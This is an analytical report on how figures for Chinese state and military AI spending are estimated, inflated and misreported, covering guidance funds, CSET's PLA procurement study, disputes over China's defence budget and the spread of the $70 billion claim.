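The $138 million figure covers Chinese civilian projects, funded through three competitive channels, that Colvin and colleagues would have placed in the US government's AI category. Most of it is a Megaproject budget that probably covered several years. The $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion range is an estimate of 2018 spending on AI research by all levels of Chinese government, including the military. It assumes that AI made up roughly the same share of spending hidden from outsiders as it did of the few programmes that publish project descriptions.

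## China's state investment funds and the gap between announced and invested money

In May 2018 the Chinese city of Tianjin announced a 100 billion yuan fund for AI, worth $15.7 billion at the time. Acharya and Arnold later estimated that all of China's state-backed investment funds put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI businesses that year, so Tianjin's announced fund alone was about twice the high estimate for the whole country.

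Tianjin's figure is the amount its fund hoped to raise, while the national estimate is for money that reached companies in a single year. Figures for 2025 and 2026 mix these two stages, and they add another difficulty because much of the money comes from Chinese state-owned companies.

### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

American writers soon treated Tianjin's plan as government spending. In 2019, The Conversation's *China is catching up to the US on artificial intelligence research* listed it as such, at $16 billion. In February 2019, the Washington think tank CNAS described Chinese national and local spending on AI as "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars" and cited at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan.

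The second was presumably Shanghai, which announced a fund of that size in September 2018, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018). The fund began operating in August 2019 with a tenth of the announced amount.

Other commentators compared Tianjin's fund with US government spending on AI research. The fiscal 2020 request from American civilian agencies was $974 million, so Tianjin alone seemed to be outspending them sixteen to one. Colvin and colleagues considered such comparisons misleading. The American figure is one year of research funding from a national government. Tianjin's figure came from a city, was not reserved for research, had no annual amount attached and did not appear to involve actual spending.

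Tianjin planned to raise most of the money for its US$16 billion AI fund from financial organisations in China and abroad, private companies and other investors, according to *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a newspaper article reposted by Chayora. The city government itself was to finance a separate 10 billion yuan fund for smart manufacturing.

The fund's AI label was also imprecise. China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* reported that 30 billion yuan would go to smart devices and to upgrading traditional industries. Colvin and colleagues concluded that the fund was mostly about robotics, which the US government counts separately from AI in its research figures.

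### How a guidance fund works

Tianjin's fund is a guidance fund. To set one up, a government body announces the fund's purpose and target size, pledges part of the money and seeks the rest from companies, banks and other investors. The government usually provides 20 to 30 percent of the target, according to Luong's (2024) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The other investors are often state-owned companies and state-run banks, so money described as "private" may also come from the state.

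Some guidance funds buy shares in companies directly. Others put money into smaller, specialised funds that do the buying. In January 2026, for example, three Shanghai funds chose 17 sub-funds for chips, biomedicine and AI. They planned to invest 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the sub-funds' combined size of 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). An analyst who added the size of the parent funds to that of the sub-funds would count the 4.71 billion twice.

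The government gives up part of its profit to attract other investors. Suppose it puts 25 million yuan into a fund of 100 million, the fund doubles in value, and the rules cap the government's gain at 10 percent. The government gets back 27.5 million yuan instead of 50 million, and the other investors share the remaining 22.5 million on top of their own gains. If the fund instead loses half its value, the government bears at least its 25 percent share of the loss. Acharya and Arnold report that the government often bears most of a fund's losses.

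This arrangement is a subsidy, but it doesn't reliably steer money to new technology. Fund managers gain little personally if a risky start-up succeeds, so they often choose established companies or industrial parks. Local officials sometimes appoint the managers or insist that they invest in particular companies or places. Luong cites a market research firm's finding that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

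Targets can also be implausibly high. One fund in Hubei province aimed to raise 1 trillion yuan, nearly a third of the province's yearly economic output. At the end of 2018, China's guidance funds for all industries had commitments of about $584 billion, roughly a third of their combined target of more than $1.7 trillion. Most were meant to invest their money over periods of up to ten years.

These proportions allow a rough estimate of how much public money Tianjin's announcement might have meant each year. If the fund had raised its whole target, with a quarter from the city, and invested it evenly over ten years, the city would have contributed about $390 million a year. If the fund had raised only a third of its target, the city would have contributed about $130 million a year, less than a hundredth of the announced total.

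### From $628 billion to between $2 billion and $8 billion

Acharya and Arnold made a similar calculation for the whole country. They listed large guidance funds and, with specialists' help, picked out 48 that seemed to focus on AI or on emerging or strategic technologies more broadly. They then reduced the funds' combined target in three steps.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Funding targets of the 48 funds | As announced | $628 billion |
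| Money raised by late 2018 | At most a third of the target | $209 billion |
| Money invested in 2018 | A fifth of the money raised | $40 billion |
| Money invested in AI businesses | 5–20% of investments | $2–8 billion |

Each assumption tends to raise the estimate. The funds probably held less than a third of their targets, because several had only been announced in mid-2018. The yearly investment rate comes from the "Big Fund", a national fund for computer chips that invested unusually fast. If the 48 funds had spread their money over ten years, the final range would have been about $1 billion to $4 billion.

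The AI share is the least supported part of the estimate. Acharya and Arnold had found that AI made up several percent of spending in two Chinese research programmes, and they assumed that its share of the funds' spending was about twice as high. No investment records support the doubling. Their estimate for the funds covers different money from their estimate for public AI research, which is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, and the two ranges are almost identical only by coincidence.

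Acharya and Arnold present the $2 billion to $8 billion as possible spending by central and local governments, but their calculation starts from the full size of the funds and never subtracts other investors' money. If governments supplied 20 to 30 percent, their own contribution was between $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion. Counting state companies and state banks as part of the government would raise that estimate towards the published range.

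Colvin and colleagues started with the total amount invested in Chinese AI start-ups. One data provider put worldwide investment in AI start-ups at $20 billion in 2018, and another put the Chinese share of AI venture capital at 29 percent. Multiplying the two gives about $6 billion from all investors. Two other estimates, one for 2017 and one for 2017 and 2018 together, came to between $6 billion and $7 billion a year. Guidance funds were only some of those investors, so Colvin and colleagues treated $6 billion as an upper limit on the funds' investment.

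If that ceiling holds, the top third of Acharya and Arnold's range is too high. The ceiling may be somewhat low, because start-up data can leave out money that guidance funds put into industrial parks or older companies, some of which may have worked on AI. Still, two methods that share almost no data both give estimates of a few billion dollars at most, while Tianjin's target alone was more than two and a half times what Chinese AI start-ups received from all investors in 2018.

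### New funds in 2025 and 2026

China has since announced larger funds. In March 2025, the head of its economic planning agency presented a national venture capital guidance fund for advanced technology, including AI. Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that it would bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms. The $138 billion is a target, and it averages $6.9 billion a year across all the technologies the fund covers.

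By December 2025, three regional funds under the national one had registered as businesses, each valued at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.1 billion), according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Together they equal about 15 percent of the national target. Registration allowed them to start operating, but it doesn't show how much they had invested.

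City funds still follow the earlier pattern. *Pudong launches fund to boost AI industry* (Pudong New Area government, 2025) describes a 2 billion yuan AI fund for a district of Shanghai, with a first instalment of 500 million yuan. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan fund in April 2026, in which a "small investment" by the city is meant to attract "large capital" from the private sector. Counting the full $2.9 billion as AI spending by Guangzhou's government would repeat the mistake about Tianjin.

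State money has also reached leading AI developers. According to China Daily, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, gained several state-backed shareholders, including a Beijing AI fund and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile. Unlike the targets above, this money has already been invested.

The state's contribution to DeepSeek, another leading developer, is less clear. In June 2026 the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was reportedly completing talks to join the company's first round of outside funding, according to The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* (2026). The Information reported that month that DeepSeek had closed a round of more than $7 billion. That total includes money from all the investors, so it can't be used as the state's contribution.

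ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts guidance funds' committed capital across all industries at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). Commitments are closer to actual funding than targets are, but this total covers two decades and includes electric vehicles, renewable energy and telecoms.

The $6 billion ceiling for 2018 is also out of date. Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Guidance funds could therefore be investing far more in AI now than they did in 2018.

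### Forecasts that credit the government with AI spending

The largest recent figures are for capital spending on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment. Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital spending would be 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with up to 400 billion from the government, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. Tech Wire Asia put the government's share at $56 billion. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast by Renmin University researchers for the same year, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* gives an estimate for 2026.

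| Forecast | Year | Amount | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2025 | 600–700 billion yuan | Government (up to 400 billion) and companies |
| Renmin University | 2025 | 490 billion yuan | Technology giants and the three big state telecoms companies |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 932 billion yuan | Technology and telecoms companies, AI developers and data centre operators |

The two forecasts for 2025 are hard to reconcile. If the government spent 400 billion yuan, Bank of America's total would leave 200 to 300 billion for companies, but the Renmin researchers expected 490 billion from a group of large companies alone. Rhodium Group's growth rate for 2026 implies that companies spent about 460 billion yuan in 2025, which supports the Renmin figure.

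A likely explanation is that one forecast counts some state-owned companies as government and the other counts them as companies. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build data centres and sell services, but the state controls them. If Bank of America counted them as government, much of the $56 billion is their investment rather than money from a public budget. Adding the Renmin figure to the bank's government figure would then count that investment twice.

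A plan for data centres raises the same problem. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years, with state firms such as China Mobile running most of the centres. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) added that sovereign debt would help pay for it, so some of the money may well be public.

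Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had already used the figure in January 2025, when they projected that new data infrastructure would bring about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. That total includes spending by companies. The reported plan may go further than the old projection, but adding the two together would probably count the same data centres twice.

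Spread evenly over five years, the 2 trillion yuan data centre plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year, the same as Bank of America's upper figure for the government in 2025, though the match could be a coincidence. In October 2026 the bank forecast $1.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in China from 2026 to 2030, according to 中金在线's *美银：预计2026至2030年中国AI基础设施资本开支达1.5万亿美元 新增35至45GW数据中心容量* (2026). The plan would cover about a fifth of that, even if all of its money were public.

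### State support that research budgets miss

An estimate that counted only research and ignored the funds would miss many forms of Chinese government support for AI, and these are probably becoming more important. A 2026 report by the American research organisation RAND found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases had levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened. The authorities were relying more on guidance funds, directed lending and instructions to companies. An estimate based on research grants could therefore stay flat while state support increased.

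Some of this support is easy to count. Shanghai has a 1 billion yuan ($139 million) programme that subsidises computing power, AI models and training data, according to AI News. Of that, 600 million yuan is for computing power. Any sensible definition of government AI spending would include the programme, though most of the money isn't for research.

Bank loans are harder to account for. State banks have begun lending to AI companies based on their computing power and their use of tokens, the units of text that language models process. These loans are typically several million yuan each, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese banks launch token loans to fund AI firms* (2026). Larger state-owned borrowers can often press banks for lower interest rates, according to Rhodium Group's *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026).

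Loans have to be repaid, however, so the state's support is the discount on the interest rate. If a company borrows 1 billion yuan at one percentage point below the rate it would otherwise pay, it saves 10 million yuan a year. Counting the whole loan as state spending would overstate one year's support a hundredfold. Counting only the discount would understate the support if no ordinary bank would have lent to the company.

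Spending by companies that the state owns, wholly or in part, is the hardest to classify. According to Luong, a subsidiary of a state-owned electronics group holds 36 percent of Hikvision, a large maker of AI surveillance equipment. Officials can also steer private investors without spending public money, by signalling which industries they favour. Colvin and colleagues accepted that state-owned companies sometimes put policy ahead of profit, but classed them with ordinary businesses. Otherwise they would have had to decide, probably purchase by purchase, how much of each company's spending to attribute to the government.

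Leaving out spending by state-owned companies makes the Chinese total too low by an unknown amount, but counting all of it makes the total too high, because China Mobile would build some data centres whoever owned it. A measure of state support should count only the extra spending caused by government pressure or cheap financing, which outsiders have no good way to observe.

### What an equivalent American figure would include

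Bank of America's $56 billion estimate of Chinese government AI spending is about thirteen times NITRD's estimate for federal AI research in the United States, which was about $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. But the Chinese figure covers data centres and equipment, possibly including those of state telecoms companies, while the American figure covers only research.

To compare what the two governments spend, an analyst would count only the public share of each Chinese fund, along with research, subsidies and the value of cheap loans. For the United States, the analyst would count federal and state research, purchases of AI, tax breaks, subsidised loans and public venture capital. The United States has long had public venture programmes. Acharya and Arnold name In-Q-Tel, which invests for the intelligence agencies, among the models for China's guidance funds. According to The Wire China, the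 Trump administration has also discussed buying shares in OpenAI and other AI companies, and any such purchases would count too.

Government computing would belong there too. The closest American counterpart to China's data centre plan is the Pentagon's $46 billion request for an AI arsenal, which is also a multi-year plan.

A comparison that counts the full size of China's funds and the spending of its state-owned companies must also count American private investment, because private companies do much of the same work in the United States. Acharya and Arnold expected in 2019 that such a comparison would favour the United States, and the figures for 2026 support this. Rhodium Group puts AI capital spending by the Chinese companies it studied at $139 billion, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. In the first quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion,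 more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups, although the two totals come from different datasets.

These totals cover national investment, so they don't show which government invests more. China's total is smaller, but its government may well account for a larger share of it. Rhodium Group expects China's state-led investment to remain focused more on chips than on the companies that develop the most advanced models, so the comparison also depends on whether chip factories count as AI.

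### What the fund figures measure

Tianjin's $15.7 billion was a target for money from many investors over an unstated number of years. The $2 billion to $8 billion is a deliberately generous estimate of what 48 guidance funds invested in AI businesses in 2018, including money that didn't come from governments. The $6 billion ceiling is the venture capital that Chinese AI start-ups received from all sources in 2018. Bank of America's $56 billion is a forecast of the most the government would contribute to AI capital spending in 2025, and it may include investment by state-owned companies.

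## The Chinese military's AI purchases and the $1.6 billion estimate

*Harnessed Lightning*, a report for CSET by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), concludes that China's military probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The AI contracts they found with a stated price add up to $49 million. They reached the larger figure by assuming that AI's share of the contract notices they could read was also its share of the military's whole equipment budget.

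The size of China's military budget is disputed. The official figure for 2024 was $232 billion, while the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put the 2022 total at about $711 billion. Applying the same AI share gives an estimate of AI spending anywhere from $1.4 billion to $5.5 billion, depending on the budget figure and the currency conversion.

### From 66,207 notices to 343 AI contracts

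Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publish notices when they want to buy something and when they award a contract. State-owned defence companies do the same. CSET collected the notices that appeared between 30 March and 1 December 2020, and Fedasiuk and colleagues narrowed them down in steps.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Procurement notices of all kinds | 66,207 |
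| Contract awards | 21,086 |
| Awards open to the public | 18,354 |
| Public awards matching at least one of 14 keywords | 523 |
| Awards judged to involve AI or autonomy | 343 |
| AI awards with a stated price | 205 |

The keywords included "artificial intelligence" and "computer vision", but also "automatic", "unmanned", "robot" and "learning". Some were too broad, such as the Chinese word for "learning", which matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The researchers read the 523 matches and removed 180, among them contracts for automatic drills and drone wing parts. They kept off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, so the remaining 343 contracts reflect a generous definition of AI.

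The priced contracts were small, averaging about $240,000 and ranging from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data. An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which would be around $500 million, but the average price and the dollar total both imply about 350 million yuan. The larger figure appears to be ten times too high, and anyone who converts it back into dollars will repeat the error.

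### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

The 343 contracts were 1.9 percent of the public awards. Fedasiuk and colleagues converted that share into dollars by applying it to an estimate of the PLA's equipment budget. China last published that budget in detail for 2017, when it was 41 percent of the official defence budget. They applied the same percentage to the 2021 defence budget of $209 billion, which gave $86 billion for equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is about $1.6 billion.

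The estimate is weak because it treats AI's share of contracts, 1.9 percent, as its share of spending. The 18,354 awards range from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones, and each counts equally. The $86 billion also has to pay for warships and fighter aircraft. If the average equipment purchase cost twice as much as the average AI purchase, the estimate would fall by half, to about $0.8 billion.

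The result also depends on whose contracts are counted, because the same scaling gives quite different totals for different groups of buyers. The PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the public contracts but 188 of the AI ones. The other buyers were mostly state-owned defence companies, along with research institutes and regional commands.

| Contracts counted | AI share | Share of $86 billion |
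|---|---|---|
| All public awards | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| All public awards, but with AI vehicles not counted as AI | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| Awards by the five service branches | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |
| Awards by all other buyers | 1.1% | $0.9 billion |

There is a case for using the service branches' figure of 5 percent. The branches buy equipment for military operations, while a state-owned aircraft maker also buys parts and factory supplies for products it will later sell to the military. Combining the two kinds of buyer dilutes the AI share. But the 5 percent is still a share of contracts, and nothing in the data shows that it is closer to AI's share of the branches' spending.

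### The purchases missing from the count

Of the 66,207 notices, 14,024 were confidential and 2,270 secret. A smaller share of the contract awards, about 12 percent, were confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues left these out of the AI count because they contained too little information. Including them would not change the estimate if AI were as common in them as in public contracts, because the method already scales up to the whole equipment budget. The estimate would rise only if AI were more common in them, which is plausible but unproven.

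Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's equivalents of major American weapons programmes are probably classified or otherwise missing from the data. They also point out that much of the spending on a technology as new as AI goes to research and development instead of finished products.

For these reasons they call the $1.6 billion a floor, as does CSET's summary. The missing purchases suggest that the true figure is higher. But strictly, a floor is an amount that spending can't be below, and only the $49 million in the data meets that test. The $1.6 billion would be too high if AI contracts were cheaper than average or if the definition of AI let in too much ordinary equipment.

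Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI. The lower figure covers equipment, but they took the upper one from CSET's earlier guess that Chinese defence research on AI came to no more than $2.7 billion in 2018. Equipment money is largely separate from research money, so the two figures can't serve as the ends of a single range. If both were right, the total could be as high as $4.3 billion.

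### Later counts of notices and suppliers

CSET has since studied much larger sets of Chinese military notices but has not produced a new national total. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with available prices totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is close to the 2020 average.

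If the other 767 contracts had the same average price, the whole set would be worth about $730 million over two years. That is still less than a quarter of what the PLA would have spent at $1.6 billion a year. McFaul and colleagues didn't extrapolate a budget from their total, and they warn that it can't represent all of the PLA's AI purchases because it leaves out classified documents. It is also missing a batch of contracts from the first four months of 2023.

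The months with complete data, May through December, allow a limited comparison between 2023 and 2024. The number of AI awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, although the report gives 16 percent. Their total value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

The two studies searched for purchases differently, so comparing them can't establish that purchases almost quadrupled from 2020, when eight months of notices yielded $49 million. McFaul and colleagues used a far longer list of keywords than the earlier study, including "large language model" and "Internet of Things", and had a language model check the results. They also counted virtual reality equipment and data collection. Some of the increase is probably real, but nobody has applied one method to both periods.

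*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers an earlier stage of purchasing, when the PLA invites companies to bid. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Many were for relatively small sums, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. This fits the suspicion that the largest programmes don't appear in public notices.

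The study describes what the PLA wanted, such as software to help commanders make decisions and sensors to find ships and submarines, but its summary gives no spending total. Adding up the requests wouldn't provide one, because some never lead to a contract and others appear again as awards. The study would also be difficult to repeat because the documents are no longer online.

The notices are more useful for identifying suppliers, which doesn't require knowing what the PLA spends. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI contract. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But among organisations with two or more contracts, companies that reported no state ownership won more in total than either of the other groups. Private companies also lead in military purchases of tools built on the Chinese language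 model DeepSeek, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

### How the estimate became a claim of parity

Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their range for China with estimates of US military AI spending in 2020, which ran from $800 million to $1.3 billion, and judged the two countries' spending to be "likely on par". The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported that China appeared to be spending about the same as the US military. A notice on CSET's website, linking to a South China Morning Post article, went further, saying China's military "could be investing more".

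But the Chinese figure, unlike the American one, includes autonomy. The same passage of the report puts American spending on unmanned and autonomous systems at an additional $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, and according to an endnote, the Chinese search covered both AI and autonomy. Including autonomy on both sides raises the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion. China's $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion is then between a third of the American total and slightly more than all of it. Parity is possible on these numbers, but an American lead is more likely.

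A more recent comparison pairs the $1.6 billion with the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2024. The two figures measure such different things that their closeness does not show that the two militaries spend similar amounts on AI.

| | China, $1.6 billion | United States, $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Contracts from 2020, budget from 2021 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
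| Kind of money | Equipment purchases | Research request to Congress |
| Coverage | AI and autonomy, including drones | AI, workforce development and data management |
| Source | Share of a sample, scaled up | Pentagon's own count, with no published list |

Updating the Chinese estimate with the official 2024 budget and leaving everything else unchanged gives $1.8 billion, which coincidentally equals the Pentagon's figure. But this update assumes that AI's share of Chinese military contracts stayed at its 2020 level even as large language models arrived, which is hard to believe.

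A fairer comparison would use priced contracts on both sides. The $535.5 million in Chinese contracts that McFaul and colleagues found covers roughly the same two years as Fortune's $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts. The two totals differ in scope, since the Chinese one includes autonomous vehicles and the American one leaves out open-ended contracts. Both also miss classified purchases, so the comparison reflects disclosed spending more than actual spending.

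### The dispute over China's total military budget

Uncertainty about China's military budget carries over to any estimate calculated as a percentage of it. China's official figure for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at the market exchange rate. Most specialists think the real total is higher, because the official budget leaves out items such as the paramilitary police and some military research.

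The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, also at the market rate. In recent years SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies have put the total 27 to 33 percent above the official figure.

Some estimates are much larger. In 2021 The Economist reported that China's military spending had reached two-thirds of the American level, and in 2023 the US senator Dan Sullivan said it was probably close to $700 billion. In 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute tried to work out how the US government might have arrived at that number. Her estimate for 2022, as reported by Business Insider, was $711 billion, nearly equal to the American defence budget of about $740 billion and more than three times China's official $229 billion. *China's Hidden Military Spending*, in National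 Review, argues for such figures on the grounds that Beijing leaves a lot of spending out of its official figure and that money buys more in China.

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, accept both points but argue that the highest estimates apply them badly. They estimate that China's defense spending for 2024 totaled $333 billion at the market exchange rate, or $471 billion after adjusting for purchasing power.

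Their first objection is that an analyst who adds omitted items to China's military spending has to add similar items for the United States, which also keeps some military costs outside its defence budget, including veterans' benefits and the Coast Guard. A 2020 study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, removed research from the American total but compared it with a Chinese total that included extra research. When Fravel and colleagues counted similar items for both countries, American spending was $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and China's was 36 to 38 percent of that.

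This ratio does not depend on the $369 billion budget for American veterans, which pays more for past wars than for current military strength. Without the additional items on either side, China's adjusted official budget of $321 billion is 38 percent of the Pentagon's $846 billion.

### Purchasing power applied to an army

The second objection is about currency. The purchasing power rates in the article come from a 2017 World Bank price survey, when the market exchange rate was about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Across the whole Chinese economy, 4.2 yuan bought what a dollar bought in the United States, so the yuan went about 1.6 times as far as the market rate implied. For machinery and equipment, however, it took 9.3 yuan, so comparable equipment cost a Chinese buyer more than the market rate implied, partly because of import barriers and the cost of learning to use foreign technology.

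These rates are easy to misread, because a lower number of yuan per dollar means the yuan has greater purchasing power. Fedasiuk and colleagues write in an endnote that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar. They seem to have mistaken a rate of about four yuan per dollar for a fourfold advantage. The slip doesn't affect the $1.6 billion estimate, which they converted at the market rate.

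China's advantage is greatest in soldiers' pay. An influential 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson used wages across the economy to put the rate for military labour at 1.2 yuan to the dollar. Fravel and colleagues compared actual pay instead. A junior American sergeant earned about $2,730 a month and the Chinese equivalent about 7,300 yuan, which gives a rate of 2.7. At that rate Chinese soldiers are still cheap, but they cost more than twice as much as Robertson's rate implies. The comparison treats the two sergeants as equivalent, although American sergeants do many jobs that officers do in China.

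Fravel and colleagues therefore used separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment. Using the whole-economy rate for everything would turn their 2.4 trillion yuan total into about $570 billion. That is still well short of $711 billion, which would require larger additions to the budget, a conversion that gives even more dollars per yuan, or both.

Their conversion rate for equipment may not suit military purchases, because the World Bank's category covers machinery in general. A Chinese shipyard building a frigate from domestic steel may get much better value than a factory importing machine tools. But if equipment is 41 percent of the official budget, converting it at the whole-economy rate would raise their total only from $471 billion to about $560 billion.

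As a further check, Fravel and colleagues looked at what China's military owns and found fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from a country spending $700 billion a year. This is weaker evidence, since the United States built up its forces over decades of higher spending, but it fits the lower estimates better. In a follow-up article, *China's Defense Spending* (2024), they wrote that American political and military leaders were still repeating the $700 billion figure.

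### One AI share, several budgets

The effect on an AI estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose that equipment is 41 percent of China's military spending and AI is 1.9 percent of equipment, as in *Harnessed Lightning*. AI then accounts for about 0.78 percent of the total. For the official 2024 budget that is 13 billion yuan:

1,670 billion yuan × 0.41 × 0.019 = 13.0 billion yuan

At the market rate in early 2024, about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, this comes to $1.8 billion. The next table repeats the calculation with the larger budget and the other two exchange rates.

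| Total military budget | Market rate (7.2) | Whole-economy rate (4.2) | Equipment rate (9.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 1,670 billion yuan | $1.8 billion | $3.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| With omitted items, 2,396 billion yuan | $2.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.0 billion |

SIPRI's $336 billion for 2025 also gives $2.6 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's $711 billion, already adjusted for purchasing power, gives $5.5 billion. The highest result is about four times the lowest, although all of them use the same assumed share of AI in Chinese military spending.

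However, the larger budgets shouldn't all be multiplied by the same 0.78 percent AI share, because some of the spending they add is more likely to include AI than the rest. More than a third of the omitted spending that Fravel and colleagues added is for pensions and support for military families, which involves no AI purchases. About another third is for research, which may include a good deal of AI.

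Fedasiuk and colleagues found suppliers using processors from the American companies Nvidia and Xilinx. The market rate is a reasonable choice for such imports, though it would overstate what the money buys if sanctions push up the price. The whole-economy rate is hard to justify for AI equipment, so the $3.1 billion and $4.4 billion results are the least useful in the table.

A better figure for China's total budget would remove only part of the uncertainty. The AI share of contracts ranged from 1.1 to 5.0 percent depending on the buyer, and this variation changes the estimate even more than the choice of budget and exchange rate does. The 1.9 percent figure also dates from 2020, and the later studies don't include the proportion of all public awards that involved AI, so they can't be used to update it.

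### What the figures measure

The $1.6 billion is an estimate of what the PLA would spend on AI and autonomous equipment in a year if they made up the same share of its equipment budget as of its public contracts in 2020. The $49 million is the total value of public AI contracts from eight months of that year that stated a price. The $535.5 million is the same measure for 2023 and 2024, with incomplete data for some months. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion is a request for research money in a later year. The $711 billion is an estimate of all Chinese military spending in 2022, expressed in American purchasing power, so AI figures derived from it can't be compared with figures that use the market exchange rate.

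## How the figure of $70 billion for Chinese AI spread

In July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. By the end of 2019, people in Washington were citing the $70 billion as the amount the Chinese government would spend. Acharya and Arnold estimated that the government spent no more than $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, about an eighth of the $70 billion.

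Both estimates could be right, because Jamieson never said the money was public or for research. Similarly, when China set a goal in 2017 of having a core AI industry worth about $150 billion a year by 2030, some writers reported the figure as planned spending.

### The general's estimate

Jamieson, who was in charge of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance at Air Force headquarters, gave the estimate at an Air Force Association breakfast in Washington. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she had just described China's plan for a domestic AI industry "boasting [$]150 billion in cash", and she offered her own figures to put that number into perspective. She referred to "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China", so she probably meant the whole Chinese AI market, including what companies spend. The method behind the estimate is not public.

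The forecast implied growth of 80 percent a year for three years. It also put spending in 2020 above the Chinese government's target for the size of its core AI industry in 2025. Jamieson's $70 billion was more than 450 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time, while the government's plan, translated in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), aimed for a core industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025.

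That isn't impossible, since the plan also expected related industries to pass 1 trillion yuan by 2020, and a broad definition of AI systems could include some of that. But the Internet Society of China put the country's AI market in 2020 at only 71 billion yuan ($10.3 billion), according to a blog post by the investment firm Rebellion Research. Someone may have mistaken 71 billion yuan for about $70 billion, but there is no evidence of this.

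The $70 billion figure is hardly credible as an estimate of government spending on AI research, because it is more than Chinese governments reported spending on research in all fields in 2018.

### How it became government spending

One of the first reports, Pawlyk's *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), quoted both of Jamieson's estimates accurately. It also quoted her challenge to "compare what we're spending to what China is spending", but then gave US figures only for the Pentagon. This left readers comparing all of China's AI spending with the budget of one US department.

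The Pentagon figures were inconsistent. Pawlyk wrote that the Pentagon was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI, but also cited a count by the data company Govini of $7.4 billion for emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, with about 33 percent of it, or $2.4 billion, for AI.

Defense Daily's *Air Force Readying New ISR Flight Plan Next Month* reported the same speech. It stated that "China spent $12 billion on AI in 2017" and that the number was expected to grow to $70 billion, attributing both figures to Jamieson. It left out the words "estimate", "systems" and "at least", as well as "in China", which had made it clear that the figure covered spending within the country, not necessarily by its government.

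A year later, in July 2019, the figure appeared without its author's name in *America is in an AI fight for its life*, an opinion article in The Hill. Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and Dan Wood, an army officer on a fellowship there, wrote that "it is estimated" that China's AI spending would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. They began the sentence by calling Beijing's budget numbers opaque and unreliable, so a reader would naturally take the $70 billion for state money. The next sentence contrasted it with the Pentagon's plan to invest about $4 billion in AI research in fiscal 2020.

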